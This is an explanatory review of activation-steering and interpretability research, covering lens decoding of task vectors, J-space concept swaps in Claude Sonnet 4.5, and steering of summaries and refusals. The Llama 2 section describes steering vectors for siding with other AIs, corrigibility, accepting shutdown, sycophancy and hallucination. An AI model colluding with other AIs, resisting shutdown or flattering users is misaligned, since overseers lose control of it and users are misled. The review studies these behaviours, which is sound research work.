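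Nadaf also tested whether the middle layers hold the answer in a form that the plain logit lens fails to decode, using a version of the tuned lens that rescales and shifts each coordinate before decoding. The test covers 14 cases instead of ten, and at least one of the additional cases is sentiment reversal, which is scored differently in the main count. The tuned lens recovered the answer in only one case, first letters in the instruction-trained Llama, where accuracy rose from 4.7 to 12.8 per cent. This rules out a simple difference in scale but not a rotation, which rescaling separate coordinates cannot undo. J-lens vectors could correct for a rotation because they use a full matrix for each layer.

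A small neural network trained to predict the answer from the unsteered activations did better, recovering five of the original ten cases. A case counted as recovered if the network beat an identical one trained on shuffled answers by at least five percentage points. This was almost impossible in three of the five remaining cases, which involve object colours. There are so few common colours that the network trained on shuffled answers already had the correct one in its top ten 88 to 99 per cent of the time. Only the other two cases, first letters in the base Llama and synonyms in the instruction-trained Mistral, are plausible examples of answers that none of these methods could read.

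The tokens of the steering vectors themselves are more direct evidence of whether words explain the steering. Nadaf decoded each vector and counted how many of its top 50 tokens were correct answers to any example in the task. The average was between 0.3 and 3.5 per cent, depending on the model. Even vectors that steered with over 90 per cent accuracy decoded to fragments such as "deo" and "aday". The count would miss "helmets" if "helmet" were not one of the test words, but those fragments aren't plausible answers to anything. Decoding with the tuned lens raised the overall average only from 1.8 to 2.3 per cent.

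The vector for first letters was an exception. In the base Llama model, about 82 per cent of its top tokens were single characters, though not the letters the examples required. Like the rebuilt vector for capitals, it seems to promote the right kind of answer while the prompt determines which one.

Nadaf also applied the lens after steering, and in Mistral it could then often decode the answers. For object colours in the instruction-trained version, lens accuracy rose from 1.2 to 91.8 per cent. So a vector that doesn't itself decode to the answer can cause later layers to produce activations that do decode to it through W_U. Llama and Gemma showed almost no such change where the lens had originally failed, though the scoring problem makes those results hard to trust.

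### Splitting a concept vector in two

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic split vectors from the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 while keeping the original vectors. They did this using J-lens vectors, which are token directions corrected for depth. An activation's dot products with all the J-lens vectors also rank the tokens it favours, much as the logit lens does, and the researchers call this readout the J-lens.

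They first computed a vector for each concept by recording the residual stream just before the model answered "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. This is a contrastive direction with many concepts on the negative side instead of one opposite. They then searched for the weighted sum of 16 J-lens vectors, with no negative weights, that came closest to the concept vector. This sum is the concept vector's J-space component, and the rest of the vector is the remainder.

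The J-space component typically held only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance (its squared length). Some of that may be chance, because in a space of 10,000 dimensions, the best 16 of 100,000 random directions would capture about 2 per cent of any vector's variance.

To test the two parts, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Each intervention swapped the activation's components along the vectors for two items, such as "soccer" and "rugby", and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The new item was never among the model's ten most likely answers before the swap, and the swap succeeded if the new item entered the top five.

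They ran a similar test on concepts that the model has to infer without naming. For instance, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to infer "spider" from the description and then answer 8. For each unspoken concept, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that hinted at it in different ways and subtracted the average for all the concepts. The J-space component of these vectors, now built from 25 J-lens vectors, accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. A swap succeeded if the model's top answer changed to the one that fitted the new concept, such as 6 for "ant". The table gives the success rates in per cent.

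| Swap along | Naming an item | Answering through an unspoken concept |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 88 | 60 |
| J-space components | 59 | 61 |
| Remainders | 5 | 28 |
| Remainders, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 0 | 6 |

The naming test is nearly circular, because J-lens vectors are directions that tend to make the model say particular words and the test measures whether it says them. The comparison also made every change to the activation the same size, although in an actual concept vector the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space component. It therefore shows which part has more effect per unit length, not which part contributes more to the vector's total effect.

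Another experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers added a vector while the model read a prompt, then asked it whether it could detect an implanted thought. The vector's J-space component led the model to report the right concept nearly as often as pure J-lens vectors did. The rest of the vector rarely did, even at several times the strength.

The unspoken concepts are a better test because the correct answer differs from the word the researchers swapped in. When they replace "spider" with "ant", the model has to use the new animal in a further step to answer "6". On this test, the J-space component was as effective as the J-lens vectors themselves, despite its small share of the variance. This is much stronger evidence that token directions can do more than promote their own words.

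The remainder also worked in 28 per cent of trials, mostly because later layers converted it into token directions, much as the answers became readable in Mistral after steering. When the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their unsteered values at every layer and position, so that later layers couldn't write the new concept there, the success rate fell to 6 per cent.

One likely reason such a small part of a vector can have so much influence is that the model's weights respond strongly to J-lens vectors. This effect peaked in the middle of Sonnet 4.5, where the next feed-forward layer amplified J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions.

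The other reason is that a difference of averages picks up everything that varies along with the concept. The researchers derive a formula for this when they extend their method to words that consist of several tokens. Let $g(h)$ be the probability that the model will say a word when the residual stream is *h*, and $\bar{g}$ its average. If activations followed a multivariate normal distribution, the average activation before the word, $\mu_w$, would differ from the overall average μ by

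$$\mu_w - \mu = \frac{1}{\bar{g}}\,\Sigma\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(h)]$$

The gradient term is roughly the word's J-lens vector, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The researchers multiply the difference by Σ⁻¹ to recover the useful direction. Park and colleagues make a similar correction, but they use the covariance of the rows of W_U instead of the covariance of the activations.

The formula also explains why the useful direction makes up so little of a raw difference. Suppose that only the first of two coordinates affects whether the model says the word, so the gradient points along (1, 0). If the first coordinate has variance 1, the second has variance 10 and their covariance is 3, the difference of averages points along (1, 3), and only a tenth of its squared length lies along the first coordinate. Real activations aren't normally distributed, so the formula is only a guide,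 but it shows that a direction that accounts for a small share of the variance can still account for a large share of the effect.

The 6 to 7 per cent figure could also understate how much of a concept vector consists of words, because the J-space contains only single tokens and the model splits many words into several. In one example, changing the inferred composer from Tchaikovsky to Beethoven changed the model's answer about his nationality from Russian to German. This worked with vectors for the full names but not with J-lens vectors for their first tokens. In the 16-token split, the part of a concept vector that encodes such a name would end up mostly in the remainder.

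### Why the results seem to conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from what each method preserves. Todd and colleagues search for a new vector that matches the original's top-token probabilities, without requiring it to stay close to the original. The new vector can therefore decode to the same 100 tokens but point in a direction that has no effect on later layers. The J-space component is the closest approximation to the original vector that can be built from a few J-lens vectors. The translation vector supports this explanation, since matching its top 100 tokens was useless but matching its scores across the whole vocabulary was nearly enough to reproduce its effect. The explanation remains a guess for the other tasks because none of these studies splits a function vector into a J-space component and a remainder.

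Depth correction also matters, at least in the middle layers of the model. Todd and colleagues and Nadaf decode vectors with W_U or a light adjustment of it, not with the J-lens. In Claude models of three sizes, swaps along J-lens vectors changed the answer substantially more often than swaps along logit-lens vectors. In questions with an unstated intermediate concept, removing that concept's J-lens vector disturbed the output about twice as much as removing its logit-lens vector.

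But depth correction may not help with task vectors, because many of them work best in early layers. Todd and colleagues added theirs at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J. In the base Llama model, Nadaf's vectors worked best around layer 11 of 32 for antonyms and layers 6 to 7 for capitals. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, even the J-lens produces mostly noise. The Anthropic researchers don't know whether early layers lack this kind of content or the method fails to detect it. If smaller models are similar, the J-lens would probably not make the tokens decoded from early task vectors much more readable.

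The best-supported explanation is that naming a concept differs from carrying out a task, so the two need not depend on token directions to the same degree. In the experiment with unspoken concepts, each swap changes the input to an operation. For example, "spider" becomes "ant", while the prompt's instruction to count legs stays the same. A function vector instead supplies the operation, such as "give the opposite", and leaves the input word unchanged.

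In Sonnet 4.5, changing the direction for a language's name changed what the model inferred about a passage's language, but not the language it wrote in. Anthropic researchers swapped the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a question about a Spanish passage. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The translation vector in GPT-J did change the language of the output, sometimes for a whole sentence, although the vector's top tokens were nonsense.

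Grammatical tense shows the same separation. The researchers built a contrastive direction for past tense and removed its J-space component. Real past-tense sentences moved activations about six standard deviations along the remaining direction, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. When the researchers asked the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, the J-lens score for "past" rose, but activations hardly moved along the remaining direction. This shows that a model can represent a property without representing its name, which would explain why a vector for a grammatical task might steer well and decode badly. The researchers only read activations in this experiment, so it doesn't show that the remaining direction could steer a model into the past tense.

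The separation is not complete. In a game where Sonnet 4.5 had to decide whether to repeat its last choice, swapping J-lens vectors related to "repeat" and "switch" reversed the decision, which is closer to changing an operation than an input. Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to say, also badly damaged performance on translation and analogies. Tasks like those Todd and colleagues studied may therefore still need token directions for intermediate results, even if the vector that starts the task has no readable tokens.

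## Contrastive directions in open-ended text

The behaviours that researchers most want to control, such as sycophancy and refusal, have few characteristic words and are more like a grammatical task than a topic. Contrastive directions can change them, but the results vary with the behaviour, the input and the form of the test.

### Seven behaviours in Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues used 290 to 1,000 multiple-choice questions to build each vector for Llama 2 Chat, a family of chatbot models from 2023. They added or subtracted the vector at layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter model, with a multiplier of 1, and then asked 50 new questions in each of two forms. For multiple-choice questions, the score was the average probability of the letter that showed the behaviour. For open-ended questions, GPT-4 scored the model's written reply. The paper describes this scale as 1 to 10, but the scoring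 instructions start at 0.

| Behaviour | Letter, subtract | Letter, no vector | Letter, add | Text, subtract | Text, no vector | Text, add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
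| Accepting shutdown | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

Panickssery and colleagues use the name "survival instinct" for the behavior listed in the table as accepting shutdown, but under their scoring instructions, replies that accept being switched off score higher. In one sample, adding this vector produced a reply that invited the user to unplug the model.

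Adding a vector always gave a higher score than subtracting it, both in multiple choice and in free text, but the size of the effect in multiple choice did not predict its size in free text. Across the seven behaviours, the rank correlation between the two effects was about −0.07. Adding the refusal vector instead of subtracting it raised the multiple-choice score from 0.42 to 0.89, but raised the score for written replies only from 4.60 to 4.62. With the vector for siding with other AIs, the model gave the matching answer letter a probability of 0.75, yet its written replies scored below 1 out of 10. The vector for immediate rewards had one of the smaller effects in multiple choice and by far the largest in free text.

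*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes this transfer to free text as limited, whereas Panickssery and colleagues present it as a success. The table supports both descriptions, because the direction of the effect mostly transfers but its size doesn't.

Some of the written replies are hard to explain by token inflation. In one test, the model had to choose between a cupcake now and a double portion in 30 minutes. One reply was generated with the vector for immediate rewards added at a multiplier of 2, and the other with it subtracted at the same multiplier. Both opened by calling this a tough decision, but one chose the cupcake now and the other chose to wait. The replies use much the same words for opposite choices, and their shared opening sentence can't explain the difference.

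Another question was about the traditional filling of the tacos that Mexicans supposedly make from the pages of old books. With the hallucination vector added, the model invented the name "tortas de libros" and listed shredded meat and spices. Fixed token bonuses seem unlikely to favour that phrase, particularly since the vector came from activations at answer letters.

Panickssery and colleagues provide more systematic evidence. They added the vectors from layer 13 at other layers and scored the multiple-choice answers. The vectors also worked at neighbouring layers, and at some earlier layers they worked better than at layer 13, but their effect dropped steeply from about layer 17. As with function vectors, this drop suggests that most of the effect depends on how the model's middle layers process the vector, rather than on a direct bias towards the answer letters.

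The vectors also added to the effect of prompting. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without intervention, 0.79 with an instruction to be corrigible, 0.83 with the vector and 0.93 with both. The sycophancy vector was an exception and slightly lowered the score with or without an instruction.

To measure how steering affects general ability, Panickssery and colleagues gave the larger model 570 questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, with two answer options each. The correct answer had an average probability of 0.63 without steering, between 0.59 and 0.65 with a vector added, and between 0.57 and 0.64 with a vector subtracted. They conclude that steering does little harm, but their results support this better for adding vectors than for subtracting them. Subtracting lowered the score for six of the seven behaviours.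 The largest drop, to 0.57, came from subtracting the hallucination vector and removed nearly half of the model's lead over the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can raise an average even when it has the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, counted such inputs in 36 multiple-choice datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 500 test questions per dataset. On about a third of all questions, steering lowered the logit of the desired answer relative to the other answer. The share ranged from 3 per cent in the most reliable dataset to 50 per cent in the least reliable.

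Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training pairs that predict how reliable a vector will be. In reliable datasets, the activation differences of individual pairs point in similar directions, so their average represents most of them. The positive and negative activations are also well separated when projected onto the line through their two averages. The usual measure of this separation is the discriminability index,

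$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average positions of the two groups on the line and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are their variances. If the averages lie at 1 and −1 and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.65, *d'* is about 3.1 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, *d'* is 1 and many negative examples lie further in the positive direction than a typical positive one. A single vector can't do much for a behaviour that looks like this inside the model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* concludes that one fixed direction is often too simple an approximation to the behaviour.

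The index is useful for choosing a layer because computing it requires only the activations that went into the vector. Hundia and colleagues used it this way for five of the Llama 2 behaviours in three newer models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Testing only the three layers with the highest *d'* reduced the number of runs per behaviour from 110 (22 layers at five strengths) to 15. In multiple-choice tests, the smaller search recovered a median of 97 per cent of the improvement from the full search.

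Hundia and colleagues then repeated this with vectors from free text, where the three layers with the highest *d'* still recovered a median of 90 to 100 per cent. These percentages are relative to the best layer, so they don't show how much the vectors changed the replies. They also tried to predict success on individual inputs from where an activation lay along the line. This worked for multiple-choice datasets with a high *d'*, but in free text the predictions were inconsistent across behaviours and models. Experimenters can therefore choose a good layer with little computation, but they can't yet predict which free-text replies will go wrong.

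### Vectors that encode an answer letter

Steering may sometimes backfire because a vector built from multiple-choice pairs can encode the answer letters along with the behaviour. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) report in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that biases of this kind can account for a substantial part of the variation in how well steering works on different inputs.

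Balancing the letters removes most, but not all, of the problem. If the answer matching the behaviour is randomly assigned to A or B in each pair, typically about $1/\sqrt{290}$, or 6 per cent, of the letter difference remains after averaging over 290 pairs. This is small, but the letter difference may be much larger than the behaviour difference, especially in early layers. Panickssery and colleagues first see activations separate by behaviour about a third of the way up the model, while separation by letter is always present. Using every question twice, with the letters exchanged, makes the cancellation exact.

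If a vector only favoured one letter, and each letter were the desired answer half the time, steering would go the wrong way on exactly half of the questions. The worst datasets in the reliability study reach this figure. In the best datasets, steering goes the wrong way on 3 per cent of questions, which a letter bias can't explain unless one letter is the desired answer much more often than the other.

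In the same study, Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some of which contained no answer to the question and so serve as a control. In these, the positive prompts encouraged the behaviour and the negative prompts discouraged it, through an instruction or worked examples, and the researchers recorded the activation just before the model answered. Such a vector can't store a letter that the model has just read. It could store the letter that the model is about to write, but that letter changes from question to question and should largely cancel. All seven kinds steered about equally well on average, which suggests that the letter artefact is not the main reason these vectors work.

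Vectors made from the same questions with different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so two nearly perpendicular vectors can evidently steer the same behaviour to a similar degree. Perhaps they share a small effective part and differ in a large part that has no effect on the model, which would fit the J-space experiments, or perhaps the behaviour has more than one direction. Either way, the average difference depends on the examples used, so it is not a unique "sycophancy direction" or "corrigibility direction".

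### Likely answers instead of correct ones

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper objection in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that vectors for properties like correctness and safety mainly represent how much probability the model already assigns to an answer. A model can express one answer in many ways, so they add up the probabilities of all the continuations that lead to it. They call these continuations the answer's basin and their total probability its mass. Because models often assign more probability to correct answers than to wrong ones, a vector made by subtracting wrong-answer activations from correct-answer activations may point from unlikely answers to likely ones.

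The researchers tested steering on Gemma-3-4B, without instruction training, using questions about social bias and safety. For each dataset, they built one vector by subtracting the activations for wrong answers from those for correct answers, and added it while the model scored the possible answers. On questions where the model already preferred the correct answer, the vector raised that answer's score more than the wrong answer's. On questions where the model preferred the wrong answer, the same vector raised the wrong answer's score more.

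We would expect this if the vector made the model more confident in its existing preference. Suppose it multiplies the log-odds between two answers by 1.5. The correct answer's probability then rises from 0.7 to 0.78 if the model already preferred it, but falls from 0.3 to 0.22 if the model preferred the other answer. On a dataset where the model is usually right, the average probability of the correct answer rises, so the vector appears to promote correctness.

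Their probe experiments support the same interpretation. They trained probes to distinguish more likely answers from less likely ones, using only pairs in which both answers were wrong. The probe for Gemma-3-12B still learned something useful about correctness. On a test of school science questions, it picked the correct answer 83 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for choosing the answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability.

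This objection differs from token inflation, which adds a fixed bonus to tokens regardless of which answer the model prefers. Token inflation would explain the reversal only if the likelier answers also happened to contain the favoured words. But if Yu and colleagues are right, a successful contrastive vector may still not represent the concept it is named after. They also found that correct-minus-wrong vectors from questions where the model preferred the wrong answer pointed almost opposite to those from questions where it preferred the correct one. They compared the vectors after projecting them onto the two dimensions with the most variation, so the full vectors may be less opposed.

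Their account doesn't easily explain some of the strongest results elsewhere. In the tests by Hundia and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B chose the immediate reward on 24 per cent of questions without steering and on 98 per cent with it. A vector that reinforced existing preferences would have lowered that 24 per cent. A vector that favoured whichever answer the model considered less likely would have raised it, but would also have switched the model to the delayed reward on the questions where it already chose the immediate one, and almost none of those answers changed. If the answer letters were balanced, a bias towards one letter couldn't produce 98 per cent either. This vector seems to have promoted the behaviour itself, at least within the format of the test.

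Yu and colleagues tested steering on one small base model with fixed answer choices, so nobody knows how far the reversal extends to free text. One precaution would be to build vectors only from pairs of answers that the model considers about equally likely. However, they found that such pairs give shorter and less consistent differences. Some of a vector's apparent strength may therefore come from the gap in likelihood that the experimenter wants to remove.

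### Vectors made from written replies

The more common remedy for both problems is to drop the multiple-choice format. Hundia and colleagues used a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, to tell the model to show either a behaviour or its opposite. They collected 128 pairs of full replies per behaviour for training. They compared three ways to record the activations: averaged over the whole reply, at the reply's last token, and at the prompt's last token. Before making the two recordings from the reply, they removed the system prompt so that the vector couldn't encode its wording.

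Replies, however, have the same problem with characteristic words. Sycophantic replies probably contain more praise than critical ones, and an average over their tokens will reflect this. Recording activations just before the reply avoids the reply's own words, but the model is then about to write the first one, so the vector may contain a preference for "Great" over "Unfortunately". No position avoids this problem, though it should matter less if the replies in each group begin in many different ways.

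Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested vectors from written text on a realistic task. They asked thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters to summarize chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers, and steered the topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity of the summaries. They computed each vector from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in the chosen property. For most settings they generated 250 summaries.

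Steering worked for topic, sentiment and readability in all the models. In the smallest Llama model, the average sentiment of news summaries rose from −0.08 without steering (zero is neutral) to 0.20 at a steering strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. Prompting for a positive tone instead raised it to 0.27. In larger models, prompting matched steering. Steering had few side effects on other properties, except that steering towards toxicity also made the summaries more negative. Steering towards negative sentiment didn't make them toxic.

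These scores depend partly on which words a text contains. One of the two sentiment measures adds up ratings of individual words from a list, and the topic measures rely on which words tend to occur together. The other sentiment measure, a trained classifier, gave similar results to the word list, but a text full of cheerful words would probably score as positive on both.

One article described criticism of the airline Finnair over its flights through Ukrainian airspace. At a strength of 1.5, the smallest Llama model wrote in its summary that Finnair "was praised" for reassuring its passengers. The summary reports a different event, not just the same event in more positive words. But a bias on single words could have the same result. After "Finnair was", it could turn "criticized" into "praised", and the model would then have to supply something to praise Finnair for.

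### How the writing breaks down

Braun and colleagues multiply the raw difference between the average positive and average negative activations by the strength, so a strength of 1 moves an activation by the distance between the two averages. A strength of 2 moves it well past anything typical of the training texts, and above 2 the quality of the summaries fell substantially in every model.

They observed two stages of failure. First the model invents facts that fit the steering direction, as in the Finnair summary. This happened much more with sentiment than with readability, presumably because a writer can simplify the wording of an event without changing the facts, but can't always make it sound cheerful. At higher strengths the text collapses into repetition of words associated with the direction. A summary steered strongly towards toxicity consisted largely of one obscenity, and one steered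 strongly the other way was a string of "and and" mixed with words like "positive", "supportive" and "generous". We would expect these loops as the model nears the limit in which only the tokens the vector promotes most matter.

The table gives the thresholds for Llama 8B.

| Steering towards | Effect on the property | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | Grows steadily with strength | Match with reference summaries stable up to 1.5, then falls |
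| Toxicity | Appears only from 2 | Falls substantially above 1 |

Steering toward toxicity degrades the writing before it produces toxic text. Safety training probably suppresses toxic text until the vector is strong enough to disrupt the model's other behaviour as well. At high strength, the toxicity score alone would suggest that steering had succeeded, even though the output is a loop of swear words.

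The apparent threshold also depends on the quality measure. The share of distinct two-word sequences in a text responded most at moderate strengths. Perplexity can miss repeated two-word sequences. Neither measure detects an invented fact in a fluent sentence, and comparison with a reference summary detects one only if the wording differs enough. The first stage of failure may therefore begin at lower strengths than the thresholds suggest.

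Larger models stayed coherent and faithful at steering strengths that ruined the text of smaller ones. Adding a prompt also reduced the strength needed. In Gemma 12B, a strength of 0.5 with a prompt for positive or negative tone shifted average sentiment by about 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for the same shift. Combining prompting and steering gave the best balance of control and quality in the study, though at high strengths it damaged the text more than steering alone.

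Another remedy is to steer only when necessary. Before each token, the program projects the current activation onto the line between the two averages and skips the vector if the activation already lies beyond the average positive example. This reduced the damage in Gemma 4B but also weakened the control. Most of these remedies apply less of the vector, so some loss of control is expected.

### Steering across languages

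Steering sentiment in another language tests whether a vector's effect extends beyond particular words. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that contrasting English words can be used to steer the sentiment of text in other languages. A vector that only made the English word "good" more likely would do little to a Spanish review except perhaps make the model switch to English, so something must connect the English contrast with Spanish praise.

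That connection could lie in the later layers, which may process sentiment the same way regardless of language. It could also lie in W_U, if the rows for "good" and "bueno" point in similar directions and the direct path raises both. The result is still better evidence than a rise in English synonyms, because a vector built from English words has to affect an almost entirely different set of tokens.

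A vector that carries sentiment across languages needn't control which language the model writes. The translation vector from GPT-J could change the output language, but it is a sum of attention-head outputs, not a contrastive direction. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in Sonnet 4.5 left the model writing Spanish.

### Steering only the last token of the prompt

Most experimenters add their vector at every token of the reply. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that this limits how strongly they can steer before the text gets worse, and suggested targeting fewer positions. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) introduces Prefix Steering, which adds a contrastive vector only at the last token of the prompt and, in some versions, at the next few tokens.

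Zhu and Zhu tested it on two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In three tasks the goal was refusal of harmful requests, positive sentiment or politeness, and in two it was a particular format for the final answer to a mathematics problem. Steering one or five positions often kept much of the control achieved by steering the whole reply, with a smaller loss of accuracy on tests of knowledge or mathematics. Steering the whole reply gave stronger control in some settings. Zhu and Zhu chose the strongest settings that kept at least 80 per cent of the unsteered model's accuracy on a small tuning set, so the comparison allows for some loss of accuracy.

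Changing the activations at the last prompt token directly affects only the first word of the reply. The vector can still influence hundreds of later words, either through the text already written or through attention, because later positions can attend to the altered activations at the end of the prompt.

Zhu and Zhu analyse the attention route. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions. If steering changes that information but not the weights, then adding a vector at one position *j* with strength β has the same effect as adding it at all positions in a set *S* with strength λ, provided that

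$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight of position *i* before normalization. For 128 positions with equal weights and λ = 0.1, the single position needs a strength of 12.8. If it receives ten times as much attention as each of the others, it needs only 1.37. In OLMo 3 7B, the strength from this formula gave the closest match, on average, of those they tried. The calculation concerns the output of attention at a given moment, so it shows that the attention route is possible but not that it carries the change in behaviour.

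In the published example of refusal, the vector may have needed to change only the first word of the reply. The user asks for instructions for making a dangerous synthetic opioid, and the steered model replies "Sorry" and goes on to decline. A chatbot that has written "Sorry" will usually continue with a refusal. Similarly, the word "To" produced most of a trained vector's effect in the mathematics experiments, and a tool's name was enough to make a model adapt the rest of its call. Zhu and Zhu don't report what happens when the unsteered model has to begin with "Sorry". It would be equally useful to steer the last prompt token but force the reply to begin with the word the unsteered model would have chosen. If the model still refused, the first word couldn't fully explain the refusal.

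The first word is less likely to explain the results on the formatting tasks. One task required the model to end with a line giving the answer in plain text, although models tend to put mathematical answers in a box. The vector was the average difference between activations on prompts with and without this instruction. The model wrote its reasoning first, in a reply of up to 4,096 tokens, so the format appeared only in the last line. Steering at the start still often controlled the format, and it worked better on this task than an ordinary instruction in the prompt.

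A single opening word seems unlikely to determine the format of a line so far away. A longer opening might, for example if it stated the answer's format and the model later followed it. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that they can't distinguish a lasting change in the model's internal state from an influence that passes through the generated text. The clearest sign that the attention route matters would be steered replies that match the unsteered model's reasoning word for word and differ only in the last line.
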